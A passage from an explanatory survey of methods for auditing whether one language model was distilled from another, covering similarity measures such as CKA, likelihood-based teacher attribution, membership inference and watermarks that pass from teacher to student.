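where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If pictures and words were both complete, one-to-one records of the same events, these probabilities would be the same for both, and an image model and a language model would learn the same inner products. Real captions leave a great deal out. When Huh and colleagues used more detailed captions, agreement rose, as the argument predicts.

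The agreement was still modest. The highest overlap between language and image models was 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this score reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain.

### Similarity that arises by chance

Some of the evidence for global convergence came from how similarity was measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that raw similarity scores rise with a model's width (how many numbers make up each representation) and depth (how many layers it has). Bigger models are usually both wider and deeper, so they can appear to converge even if they don't.

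The width effect comes from small accidents that add up. One can rewrite the top of the CKA formula as a sum of squared covariances, one for each pairing of a number in model A with a number in model B. In a finite sample, even unrelated numbers vary together slightly. Because the covariances are squared, these accidents are all positive and cannot cancel. If the two models have widths d_A and d_B, and all the numbers are independent with a variance of 1, the expected sum of squares is

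d_A d_B / (n − 1)

which grows as the models get wider and shrinks as the auditor adds texts. For two sets of purely random numbers with the same width d, the CKA score comes to roughly d/(n + d). Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, tried this with 200 samples and a width of 8,192. The score was 0.976, just as the formula predicts, although the two sets had nothing to do with each other. A corrected version of CKA, which leaves out each sample's comparison with itself, gave 0.001. Real representations are much less random, so the inflation is smaller. For unrelated language models, the same correction lowered the average score from 0.72 to 0.65.

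Researchers often don't know which layers to compare, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each have 100 pairs of layers that could score highly by chance, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. Neighbouring layers have similar scores, which reduces the effective number of chances, but the best accidental score still tends to be higher for deeper models.

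To correct both effects, Gröger and colleagues keep model A's representations in order and randomly shuffle model B's, so that A's representation of one text is paired with B's representation of another. This preserves the models' widths and depths and all the values in their representations, and removes only the correct matching between the two sets. They repeat the full calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers, with the same shuffle applied to every layer.

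The p-value comes from the same count that Chen and Du used, with shuffled scores in place of comparison models. Gröger and colleagues also rescale the score. If s is the real score and c is a threshold that shuffled scores exceed only about 5% of the time, the calibrated score is

(s − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if s is below c. A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of language and image models, using 204 pairs of models and 1,024 captioned pictures. Before correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86. After correction, it was 0.45, and CKA no longer increased systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. One reason for the difference is that the chance level of neighbour overlap, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width. Gröger and colleagues conclude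 that models are converging on which things are close to each other, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry is converging.

### Neighbours or distances

A September reply, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), accepts the correction but disputes the conclusion. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on the size of every similarity. When the two measures disagree, the difference in scale or the difference in what they compare could be responsible.

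You et al. therefore built a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, they find the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that joins all the samples into one network. They count the links that two models' trees share. With the five words above, model A's tree links cat to dog, dog to wolf, wolf to car and car to bus. Model B's tree links cat to wolf, wolf to dog, dog to car and car to bus. The trees share two of four links, so the score is 0.5.

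On 204 pairs of language and image models, this global measure behaved much like neighbour overlap. After correction by shuffling, every pair was more similar than chance on both measures, similarity generally rose with model size, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. That correlation is partly due to how the measures are constructed, because the tree always includes the link from a sample to its single nearest neighbour. You and colleagues also acknowledge that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

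Their result on distances is clearer. They gave each shared link a weight that falls as the two models disagree about its length:

weight = exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

Here D_A and D_B are the distances in the two models, rescaled to make them comparable, and τ sets the tolerance. At τ = 0.1, a link that is 10% longer in one model counts for about 0.39. With this tolerance, the local measure kept 39% of its original value and the global measure kept 35%. At τ = 0.01, both kept less than 6%. The tendency of larger models to agree more also weakened at both scales, which is more informative than the lower scores because any stricter rule would lower them.

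Both groups accept that more capable models increasingly place the same things near each other, and that there is much less evidence that the exact distances match. The groups disagree about whether the shared structure extends beyond small neighbourhoods.

### The comparison an auditor needs

Shuffling tests the null hypothesis that two models' representations have no relationship at all. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know whether a language model and an image model have anything in common. But an auditor already expects two competent language models to have a lot in common, because both represent a question about tax law as closer to another question about tax law than to a recipe. The auditor would therefore learn almost nothing about distillation from rejecting the null hypothesis. You et al. rejected it for all 204 of their model pairs, even though each pair included an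 image model that could not have written training text for the other model.

The auditor's null hypothesis should be that the suspect learned independently and reached a similar level of ability. Tang and colleagues provide figures for that comparison from seven openly available language models, none derived from another, which they ran on 200 questions from a test of truthfulness. Using the corrected version of CKA, the 21 pairs scored between 0.61 and 0.80, averaging 0.69. *REEF* (2024), a method for detecting copied weights, treats models as unrelated if they score below 0.5, and none of these pairs did. When Tang and colleagues replaced the weights of all seven models with random numbers, the average fell to 0.46. Training therefore accounts for a substantial part of the similarity, even though none of these models inherited another's weights.

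Whether a similarity score is statistically significant can depend on the null hypothesis. Suppose a suspect model and its alleged teacher have a similarity score of 0.78. If none of 200 shuffled scores comes near that, the p-value under the null hypothesis of no relationship is 1/201, or about 0.005. But at least one of Tang and colleagues' 21 unrelated pairs scored higher, so the p-value under the null hypothesis of independent training is at least 2/22, or about 0.09. This second figure is rough because the pairs are not independent of one another. Each model appears in six pairs, and three of the seven models come from Alibaba's Qwen family. Still, a similarity far above chance can be ordinary for language models.

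CKA scores for related and unrelated models also overlap. One small Qwen model scored 0.674 with its developer's instruction-tuned version and 0.685 with a larger, earlier-generation Qwen model that Tang and colleagues count as unrelated. If CKA can miss the close relationship between a model and its fine-tuned version, it is unlikely to identify distillation reliably, because a distilled student may share no weights with its teacher.

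A baseline from one study may not suit another audit. *Latent-MOPD* (2026), a study of distillation from several teachers, measured CKA between a small student and six possible teachers before the student had learned from any of them. For the three teachers from the student's own model family, CKA averaged between 0.987 and 0.992 over the first 25 of 28 layers. For the three from another family, it fell to about 0.12 at the thirteenth layer and was high again by the twenty-first. An auditor could find near-perfect similarity before any distillation, or reach opposite conclusions about the same pair by looking at different layers. To be fair to the suspect, the auditor has to choose the layers, texts and version of CKA in advance, and use the same ones for every comparison model.

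Some independently trained models are similar enough that parts of one work with another. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) describes fitting a linear conversion between the final internal states of two such models. In some cases, the second model's output layer could then turn the first model's converted states into text without further training. This worked better when the models divided text into tokens in similar ways, and poorly when the first model was small. Such compatibility can arise without copying, so it does not prove that one model was distilled from the other.

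### Students with and without a teacher

The baseline shows how similar models can be without distillation, but the auditor also needs to know how much similarity distillation adds. The direct way to measure this is to train the same student design with and without the teacher, then compare each resulting model with the teacher. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) did this with image-recognition networks in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, measuring CKA at seven points in each network on 100 pictures. Because both students had the same design, accidental similarity should have affected their scores about equally, so the difference between the scores is more informative than either score alone.

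When teacher and student were both ResNets, the distilled student's internal representations were closer to the teacher's than those of an independently trained student. The gap was larger when the student learned from the teacher's output probabilities than when it learned to match one of the teacher's middle layers. But when a ResNet student learned from Swin, a network with a very different design, the distilled and independent students were about equally far from the teacher everywhere except at the final output. Distillation had made the student more accurate without making its internal organisation more like the teacher's, so an auditor relying on CKA would have had little chance of detecting the distillation.

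Other experiments confirm that a successful student can differ internally from its teacher. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues trained small classifiers to match a teacher's probabilities in the standard way. They measured similarity by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear transformation turns one representation exactly into the other. On an artificial task, the students matched their teachers' 99.9% accuracy, but the average similarity was only 0.58. On a set of photographs, the average similarity was 0.52.

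A student can closely match its teacher's predictions without matching its representations, because standard training hardly penalises errors in very small probabilities. If the teacher gives an answer one chance in a million and the student gives it one in a billion, their predictions are almost the same in practice, but the raw scores behind them are far apart, and so are the representations that produce those scores. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models' predictions can be arbitrarily close by the usual measure while their representations remain dissimilar. When Nielsen and colleagues trained students to match the teacher's raw scores instead, similarity rose to 0.999 on the artificial task and about 0.77 on the photographs. A distiller who sees only text has neither the raw scores nor the full probabilities, so low similarity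 does not rule out distillation.

The candidate most similar to a student model is not necessarily its teacher. In *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students* (2025), students of CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, had lower CKA with their teacher when the teacher was larger. These cases were chosen because the larger teacher had produced the worse student, so the pattern may not be general. But an auditor who ranked possible teachers by similarity could still rank the real one too low.

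Ojha and colleagues' most useful result for an auditor may be that distilled students picked up some of their teacher's specific weaknesses. They altered pictures slightly so that a ResNet teacher would misclassify them, then showed the altered pictures to its students. The pictures fooled the independent student 44% of the time and the distilled students 48% to 52% of the time. The distilled students had not simply become easier to fool, because in a similar experiment with a different teacher, pictures designed to fool an unrelated network fooled both kinds of student about equally. The differences are small, but there is no obvious reason for competent models to share these weaknesses.

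There is less evidence for language models. *Feature Structure Distillation with Centered Kernel Alignment in BERT Transferring* (2022) reports clearly different CKA patterns for distilled and undistilled versions of BERT, an early language model. However, its method trains the student to imitate the teacher's internal structure, which requires access to the teacher's weights. No published experiment appears to have trained a modern language model on text from another company's model, trained a matched copy without that text, and compared both with the teacher internally. Without such an experiment, an auditor who finds a CKA of 0.78 can't say whether distilled models reach that level more often than independently trained ones.

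## Testing whether a model predicts a suspected teacher's text too well

Fine-tuning raises the probability that a student assigns to its teacher's text, so an auditor can look for distillation in those probabilities instead of in the student's answers or internal states. Unlike a watermark test, this method doesn't require the teacher's owner to have marked the text in advance.

### Why likelihood alone misleads

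The likelihood of a text is the probability that a model gives it. The model reads the text one token at a time and gives a probability to each token that comes next. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 for a three-token phrase, its likelihood is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.36. Longer texts almost always have lower likelihoods, so auditors average over the n tokens and use the loss:

ℓ = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ

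The phrase has a loss of about 0.34. A lower loss means that the model predicts the text better.

A suspect model's loss on a possible teacher's answers depends partly on how easy the text is for any model to predict. An answer in standard textbook phrasing has a low loss under almost any model, while terse, idiosyncratic notes may have a higher loss even under a student that trained on them. Choosing the teacher whose answers have the lowest loss can therefore identify the wrong one. Rawat and colleagues tried this test on 19 students whose teachers they knew, with four candidates for each. It picked the right teacher for two students, while guessing would have been right for about five.

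Earlier researchers had tried the reverse, measuring how well each teacher predicts the student's text. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small and old model, on text from five larger ones. The true teacher often did not predict its student's text best, and similarity of wording identified the teacher hardly better than guessing. They got better results from grammar, by replacing each word with its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and training a classifier on the most common sequences of four. The classifier identified the right teacher for between 51% and 71% of texts, depending on the task, compared with 20% by chance. However, it had to choose one of the five teachers, so it could not show that a student had learned from none of them.

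*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) deals mainly with image models. The auditor has the student's weights, can query the teacher, and generates artificial inputs on which to compare the two.

### Comparing the suspect with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues correct for easy text with a reference model, usually an earlier version of the suspect. Text that is easy for every model to predict is easy for the earlier version too, so they measure how much better the suspect predicts the text than the earlier version did.

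The auditor starts with a list of candidate teachers and a set of prompts. The developer's own prompts are usually secret, so Rawat and colleagues use proxy prompts, which are public questions of a similar kind. They collect every candidate's answers and compute each answer's loss under the suspect S and the reference model R. The score of a candidate's answer is

score = ℓ_R − ℓ_S

which is positive if the suspect predicts the answer better than the reference does. The auditor needs token probabilities from the suspect and the reference, but only text from the candidates.

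Suppose there are two candidates, and the average losses on their answers are:

| | Teacher A's answers | Teacher B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under the reference | 0.60 | 1.40 |
| Loss under the suspect | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Score | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The score points to B because the suspect improved on the reference far more for B's answers than for A's. The raw likelihood points to A because the suspect predicts A's answers better, but the reference also predicted those answers well.

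A ranking has a winner even if none of the candidates was the teacher, so the auditor checks the winner's margin over the runner-up, which is 0.40 here. A real teacher should lead by a wide margin, while candidates that weren't the teacher should have similar scores. The auditor sets a threshold, τ, using models whose history is known, and names the winner only if its margin is significantly larger than τ.

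For that test, the auditor takes the difference between the top two candidates' scores on each of N prompts. If the differences average δ and have a standard deviation of s, the test statistic is

t = (δ − τ) / (s/√N)

With 200 prompts, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.067, a margin of 0.40 gives a t of about 9.4, which is highly significant. A margin of 0.08 gives a t of only 0.37, which is not significant. If the auditor had tested whether that smaller margin was above zero, t would have been about 2.3 and the result would have looked significant. Rawat and colleagues use the threshold because, with enough prompts, even a trivial margin is significantly above zero.

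With several candidates, one could come out ahead by luck, so they multiply the winner's p-value by the number of other candidates. They also run the test on two sets of prompts and name a teacher only if both results are significant and agree.

### Results when the teacher is on the list

Rawat and colleagues trained their own students so that they would know which teacher each one had learned from. They fine-tuned four small models separately on about 1,000 answers from each of three teachers, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, using two sets of prompts. This produced 24 students, and they kept the 19 that had improved at mathematics. The test's candidate teachers were these three and a Gemma model that had taught none of the students.

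The method ranked the true teacher first for all 19 students. For comparison, cosine similarity of embeddings found the teacher for all seven Llama students but for only one of the other twelve. The method also found the teacher for all 19 students when the auditor used programming questions, although the students had trained on mathematics.

In a separate run, Rawat and colleagues tested a student repeatedly during training. For all three teachers, the true teacher already ranked first after 32 examples. A correct identification is therefore little evidence of how much a developer took. But the student had learned nothing else since the reference, whereas a commercial model would have learned from a great deal of other text.

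The seven real students were six models that DeepSeek had openly distilled from its reasoning model R1, and s1.1-32B, an academic model trained on R1's answers. Rawat and colleagues did not know the students' exact training data or methods. R1 ranked first among ten candidate teachers for all seven students, on both sets of prompts.

The reference model has to be closely related to the student. For students built on a Llama model that already followed instructions, a similar Llama model worked well as the reference. When the reference was a base Llama model, which had not learned to follow instructions, the method never identified GPT-OSS as the teacher.

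Unusual instructions to the teacher also caused errors. When Rawat and colleagues had Llama write in a special format and did not use that format in the audit, the method correctly identified the teacher for only two of four students. Showing each candidate a few of the student's answers as examples raised the number to three.

### Deciding whether any candidate was the teacher

Ranking a list that contains the teacher is easier than deciding whether the teacher is on it. Rawat and colleagues tested the harder task by running each audit twice, once with the true teacher among the candidates and once without. When the teacher is absent, the auditor should name no candidate.

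The threshold that worked best on their own students, 0.067, was right in 65 of 76 cases. On the seven real students, it was right in 15 of 28 cases, or 53.6%. The teacher was present in half of those cases, so always claiming to have found it would have scored 50%. Most of the errors were probably false alarms, because a threshold that later worked on these models was much higher, at 0.176.

Setting a new threshold for each real student, based on the other six, raised the result to 26 of 28. The full test, with its significance requirements, then identified R1 as the teacher of six of the seven students, and identified no teacher when R1 was not on the list. It missed s1.1-32B because the margin was too small on one set of prompts. These results depended on having six known students of the suspected teacher. The owner of a closed model could train such students, but an outside auditor might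 not be able to.

Rawat and colleagues also measured what happens without such students. They set the threshold using students of two teachers, then applied it to students of the third:

| Teacher left out of calibration | Teacher correctly named | Wrong teacher named when the true one was off the list | Correct threshold decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 15 of 24 |
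| Qwen3-8B | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 15 of 24 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Total | 13 of 19 | 5 of 19 | 46 of 76 |

The first two teachers write long reasoning traces and leave a strong signal, while the Llama model leaves a faint signal and does not write long traces. A threshold suited to the reasoning teachers misses Llama's students. Including Llama's students when setting the threshold lowers it, and the auditor may then mistake an innocent candidate for a student of GPT-OSS. Rawat and colleagues call this explanation suggestive because they tested only three teachers.

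All 19 students had learned from a teacher, even when that teacher wasn't on the list, so each false accusation in the table is a misidentified teacher. The experiment doesn't measure the full test's rate of false accusations against models that had no teacher, which is what a developer who denies distillation would most want to know.

### Hidden reasoning traces

The method depends heavily on the teacher's reasoning traces. When Rawat and colleagues removed R1's traces and scored only its final answers, they did not identify R1 as the teacher of any of the seven real students.

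The cause seems to be a mismatch between what the students learned and what the auditor scored. DeepSeek's students had learned to write long traces, averaging thousands of words on these prompts, while the auditor scored R1's final answers, which averaged fewer than 300. The Llama teacher writes no separate trace, and the method ranked it first for all seven of its students. So final answers can identify a teacher if the student learned from them, though the margins for the Llama students were usually too small for a formal detection.

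Whatever its effect on security, hiding a closed model's traces also deprives outside auditors of their best evidence. If a distiller extracted the full traces, the student would have learned from text that the auditor can't obtain. The teacher's owner could run the test on those traces, but nobody else could repeat it without the owner's help. An open model whose traces resemble the hidden ones might also rank first and be wrongly identified as the teacher.

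### Unusual characters in o1's text

OpenAI's o1 shows users only a summary of its reasoning, but Rawat and colleagues found another trait that its students pick up. o1 and its successor o3 use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the set that covers unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation. The auditor prepares two versions of each o1 answer, the original and a copy in which codes replace the non-ASCII characters, such as `\u2022` for a bullet point. The auditor then measures how much better the suspect predicts each version than its reference does. If the suspect is a student of o1, its advantage should be larger on the original.

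The gap between the two improvements was 0.057 to 0.073 for four students that Rawat and colleagues trained on o1's text. For nine Llama and Gemma models that they did not expect to have learned from o1, it ranged from −0.073 to 0.037. The two ranges do not overlap, but three of the nine models had gaps significantly above zero, so the size of the gap matters more than its p-value. Rawat and colleagues used only 100 questions from one source and regard the gap as a cue that needs support from other evidence.

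The same measurement gave a gap of 0.94 for DeepSeek-R1 and between 0.32 and 0.83 for OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, depending on the model and the reference. Oddly, these gaps are much larger than those of models known to have learned from o1. The choice of reference may be one reason. The highest GPT-OSS figure came from a comparison with GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and almost any recent model has probably seen far more unusual characters than GPT-2 did. None of the nine comparison models had such a distant reference, so their gaps are a poor guide to what a model that had not learned from the suspected teacher would score against GPT-2 XL.

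### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also applied their method to three cases where the answer is unknown. They call the results preliminary, because a real model may have had several teachers at several stages, and the candidates may have learned from each other.

The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in March 2025. The reference was QwQ-32B-Preview, which the team released in November 2024, before R1 came out in January 2025. R1 ranked first on both sets of prompts, well ahead of the next candidate, so the final QwQ may have learned from R1's text. This suspicion is reasonable because the reference is closely related to the final model and R1 came out between the two, but the test can't show whether the team queried R1 or collected its text from somewhere else.

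For R1, o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top. The use of DeepSeek-MoE-16B, an older and much smaller model, as the reference weakens this result considerably. V3, R1's base model, came after the reference, so R1's improvement over the reference includes anything V3 learned from the OpenAI answers in its web data. The result is therefore compatible with DeepSeek's denial that R1 copied OpenAI's reasoning examples. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

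The GPT-OSS models have no suitable earlier version, so Rawat and colleagues used GPT-2 XL instead and warned that it was unlikely to be reliable. R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked highest, while o1 ranked low. This ranking could arise even if OpenAI didn't distill either of the two Chinese models. OpenAI could have trained GPT-OSS on o1's full traces, which the auditor can't score. If R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview resemble o1, they could rank high merely because their traces are visible. Rawat and colleagues think the three models may have influenced GPT-OSS as one lineage, but they call this highly uncertain.

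### What later training does to the evidence

Developers usually continue to train a model after distillation, and an auditor may not have the version from just before distillation. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the reference method under these conditions in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*. They used two of DeepSeek's distilled models and twelve public models that other groups had made by further training those two.

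On mathematical questions, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all twelve models when the reference was the version from before distillation, but of only three when the reference was the distilled version. The second comparison fails because the tested model and the reference had both learned from R1, so subtracting one loss from the other removes most of the evidence. An auditor who uses the most recent earlier version as the reference could make this mistake without knowing it.

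The results also depended on the kind of prompt. Even with the right reference, the method named R1 for none of the twelve on one set of conversational prompts and for four on another. Jang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 19 small students. When the calibration had not included the teacher, 43 of 76 decisions were correct, close to the original 46. But the method named a wrong teacher for 10 of the 19 students, compared with 5 in the original experiment.

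Jang and colleagues propose an alternative, SCOUT, which needs only text. Like Wadhwa and colleagues, they count grammatical patterns, but they average them into a profile for each candidate and measure the suspect's distance from it. Some profiles are close to everyone's writing, so they also measure how far the other candidates are from each profile:

Z = (suspect's average distance − other candidates' average distance) / spread of the other candidates' distances

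Suppose the suspect's distance from A is 0.30, while the other candidates' distances from A average 0.42 with a spread of 0.06. The suspect's Z for A is then −2.0. If its distance from B is 0.28, and the others average 0.30 with a spread of 0.05, its Z for B is only −0.4. The suspect is slightly nearer to B, but its closeness to A is much more unusual, so SCOUT picks A. The other candidates provide the baseline here, as the earlier version does in the reference method.

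SCOUT named R1 as the teacher of all twelve models on all four sets of prompts. In the experiment with small students, it never named a wrong teacher when the true one was missing from the list of candidates. But it did much worse when Jang and colleagues added R1's other students to the list. SCOUT then picked R1 for only one of seven suspects, while the reference method still picked it for six. An auditor who has only text may be able to identify a family of related models but not which one was the teacher.

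Further training on another teacher's answers can also hide the first teacher's traces. In 36 trials, Jang and colleagues gave students a second round of fine-tuning with 800 answers from a different teacher. SCOUT identified the second teacher in 29 trials after a tenth of that round, and in all 36 after a quarter. In a separate set of 18 trials, they removed the second teacher from the list of candidates at the end. SCOUT then identified the first teacher in six, the number expected from guessing among the three remaining candidates. A developer could therefore hide an unauthorized teacher by finishing training on a permitted one's answers, so a negative result doesn't rule out earlier distillation.

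*Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) uses likelihoods from a model trained to recognise each family's writing. It attributed two students of GPT models to the GPT family, although one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. The paper also applies the method to commercial models with no established teacher. For those models, the result shows only which family each one most resembles, and the resemblance could have an innocent cause.

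*Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses another variant of the reverse test, in which the teacher scores the suspect's answers. The auditor checks whether they score higher than independent models' answers to the same questions. This comparison is essential. When Rawat and colleagues ran a reverse test without it, they identified the teacher of all seven Llama students, but only two of the six Qwen students and none of the six GPT-OSS students.

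### Training distilled and independent copies

None of these methods directly shows what an innocent suspect would look like. Chen and Du try to find out by training shadow models, which are models with a known history that stand in for the suspect. They trained 50 independent models, which supplied the p-value in the earlier example, and 50 distilled models.

All 100 shadow models started from the same small Llama model, and each trained on a random half of 500 questions. The distilled models learned to reproduce the reasoning of the teacher, a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, while the independent ones learned from reference answers. Chen and Du then measured how well each model predicted the teacher's reasoning on every question, and compared the suspect's result with those of the two groups.

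Suppose that, on one question, the teacher's tokens have an average log-probability of −0.5 under the distilled models and −0.8 under the independent ones, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. The suspect's figure is −0.6. If both groups follow a normal distribution, the evidence from this question is the log of the ratio between the two probabilities:

λ = [(−0.6 + 0.8)² − (−0.6 + 0.5)²] / (2 × 0.2²) = 0.375

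A distilled model is about 1.5 times as likely as an independent one to produce the suspect's figure. This evidence is weak, and on a single question it is often wrong. Chen and Du measured an AUC of at most 0.67 on single questions. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen distilled case scores higher than a randomly chosen independent one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

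Summing λ over all 500 questions raised the AUC to 1.0. At a significance level of 0.02, the test detected every distilled suspect and cleared every independent one. The p-value comes from ranking whole models, so it does not assume that the questions are statistically independent.

The test also worked when Chen and Du replaced the probabilities with a count of how often the suspect model's preferred next token matched the teacher's. But the auditor still has to make the suspect continue the teacher's text from any chosen point, which some chat services may not allow.

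This perfect result depends on conditions that an auditor would rarely have. The questions came from the suspect's own training data. Chen and Du suggest that a teacher's owner could find such questions in the teacher's logs, but the owner would have to link the right accounts to the developer and then assume that the developer trained on the logged answers, which is part of what the audit is meant to establish. The suspects also had the same base model and training procedure as the shadow models. The developer of a closed model may disclose neither, and training even a few dozen copies of a leading model would be extremely expensive.

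The choice of independent models is just as important. None of the 50 learned from another model's reasoning, so a suspect that learned only from a third model might still outscore them all. To test for this, the auditor would need another group of shadow models trained on the third model's reasoning.

The distilled group has a similar problem, because suspects that had trained on paraphrases scored between the two groups. The scores separated cleanly again when Chen and Du trained new distilled models on paraphrased text, but an auditor would have to guess that the developer had paraphrased the teacher's text.

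### Finding the questions instead of the teacher

A related test can show whether a student trained on a particular question, but not whose answer it learned. It is a form of membership inference, which means testing whether particular data was used to train a model. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) developed the test in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* to find out whether benchmark questions had leaked into distillation data. Their auditor has the question but not the teacher's reasoning or answer.

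The student answers the question, always choosing its most probable next token. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a student is more often almost certain of its next token if it has trained on the question. Their score, token probability deviation, measures how far the student falls short of certainty:

score = (1/E) Σᵢ max(0, τ − pᵢ)^α

Here pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token the student writes, τ is a reference probability, and E is the number of tokens below it. Zhang and colleagues use the first 300 tokens and set τ to 1 and α to 0.6. A token with a probability of 0.99 then adds 0.06 to the sum, while one with a probability of 0.6 adds 0.58. A low score suggests that the question was in the training data.

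On a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, trained on a dataset called S1, the AUC was 0.918. Zhang and colleagues detected 47% of the training questions at a threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of unseen questions. For the same model, the AUC was much lower on other datasets, at 0.728 on LIMO and 0.649 on S1.1, which pairs the S1 questions with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The teacher's text evidently affects how well the test works, even though the score does not identify the teacher.

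*Leaky Students* (2026) extends this kind of test to students that learn from their own attempts under a teacher's guidance instead of copying finished answers. The auditor can still find signs of the training questions in the student's new attempts, even when only the text is available.

An auditor could use such a test to check whether a suspect model trained on questions from a provider's logs, which would partly address the assumption Chen and Du have to make. But the experiment's 1% error rate is per question, not per accused company. Many questions in the logs may also come from public collections, and the suspect's developer could have paired the same questions with answers from its own model.

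## Watermarks that pass from teacher to student

Likelihood tests need comparison models that weren't trained on the provider's outputs, and auditors often can't find suitable ones. A provider can avoid this problem by watermarking its model's text in advance. A watermark is a statistical bias in the text, set by a secret key. If another developer trains a student model on that text, the student picks up a faint version of the bias. The provider can then calculate how often such a bias would arise by chance, without testing any other model.

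### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known design. Before the model writes each token, the provider's software combines the preceding few tokens with the secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator. The generator splits the model's vocabulary into a green list containing a fraction γ of the tokens and a red list containing the rest. The software adds a constant δ to the raw score of every green token, converts the scores into probabilities as usual, and picks the next token. The same key and preceding tokens always produce the same green list, but changing any of those tokens produces an unrelated one.

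Adding δ multiplies a token's weight by exp(δ), which is about 7.4 when δ is 2. Suppose "big" and "large" each have a probability of 0.5 at some point in a sentence. If only "large" is green, its probability rises to 0.88. But if "Obama" has a probability of 0.99 after "Barack", its probability only falls to 0.93 when it is red and every alternative is green. The watermark therefore mainly affects text where several words would fit, and has little effect on exact facts or computer code.

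To check a text, the provider regenerates the green lists and counts the green tokens. If a text of T tokens contains G green ones, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, γ is 0.25 and a passage has 36 tokens, so an ordinary writer should use about nine green tokens. The watermarked passage has 28, which gives a z-score of about 7.3. Chance alone would produce that many green tokens in fewer than one in a billion passages.

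Another family of watermarks changes the source of randomness and leaves the scores unchanged. In the version by Aaronson and Kirchner, the key and the preceding tokens determine a random number Rᵥ between 0 and 1 for every token v, and the model picks the token with the highest Rᵥ^(1/pᵥ), where pᵥ is the token's normal probability. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is still picked with probability pᵥ. But a provider uses one key for a long time, and under that key the same few preceding tokens always favour the same continuations, so a student can learn this bias too.

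### How a student inherits the bias

Suppose that, after the words "the total", a provider's green list includes "comes" and excludes "is". The teacher's marked text will contain "the total comes" more often than its unmarked text would. A student that trains on the marked text will learn to give "comes" a higher probability after "the total", just as it learns any other pattern in the text.

The inherited bias is weak because the student learns it separately for each word sequence. The green list after "the total" is unrelated to the one after "the answer", so learning the first doesn't help the student learn the second. In the student's ordinary writing, most tokens follow sequences that were rare in the marked text, and these tokens dilute the signal so much that a standard watermark detector barely picks it up.

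*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to show that auditors could reliably recover this signal from language models. The auditor feeds the teacher's marked text through the suspect model, records which token it predicts at each position, and counts how many predictions are green. This tests the suspect on the same sequences after which it should have learned a bias. The method requires access to the suspect's predictions. If the auditor can only read its answers, they prompt the suspect with the teacher's questions and score only the tokens that follow sequences common in marked text.

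For their main experiment, Sander and colleagues had a Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, totaling about 14 million tokens. They mixed watermarked and unwatermarked pairs in six proportions and trained a Llama 1 model on each mixture. The watermark had a γ of 0.25 and a δ of 3, and each green list depended on the two preceding tokens.

| What the auditor has | Marked share of training data | P-value |
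|---|---|---|
| The student's training text and its token predictions | 1% | Below 10⁻³⁰ |
| The student's training text and its written answers | 1% | Below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| New text from the teacher and the student's token predictions | 5% | Below 10⁻⁵ |
| New text from the teacher and the student's written answers | 10% | Below 10⁻⁵ |

The last two rows are closer to a real audit, because a provider seldom knows which of its answers a developer kept. The new text still has to resemble the training data. When Sander and colleagues trained a student on marked English and tested it in other languages, the weakest result had a p-value of about 0.008.

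The watermark is also harder to detect in the student when more preceding tokens set the green list. In a separate test, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one preceding token, 10⁻¹⁰ with two and 0.04 with four. Longer sequences recur less often in the training text, so the student has fewer chances to learn what follows each one.

Without a correction for repeated text, the test can falsely flag models that never trained on the teacher's text. The auditor shows the suspect marked text, and any model may repeat a phrase from its prompt. The repeated phrase contains many green tokens, so the suspect looks biased toward them. When Sander and colleagues left this uncorrected, models that had seen no marked text in training had an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the test of written answers. After they excluded sequences that had already appeared in the prompt and counted each remaining one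 only once, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

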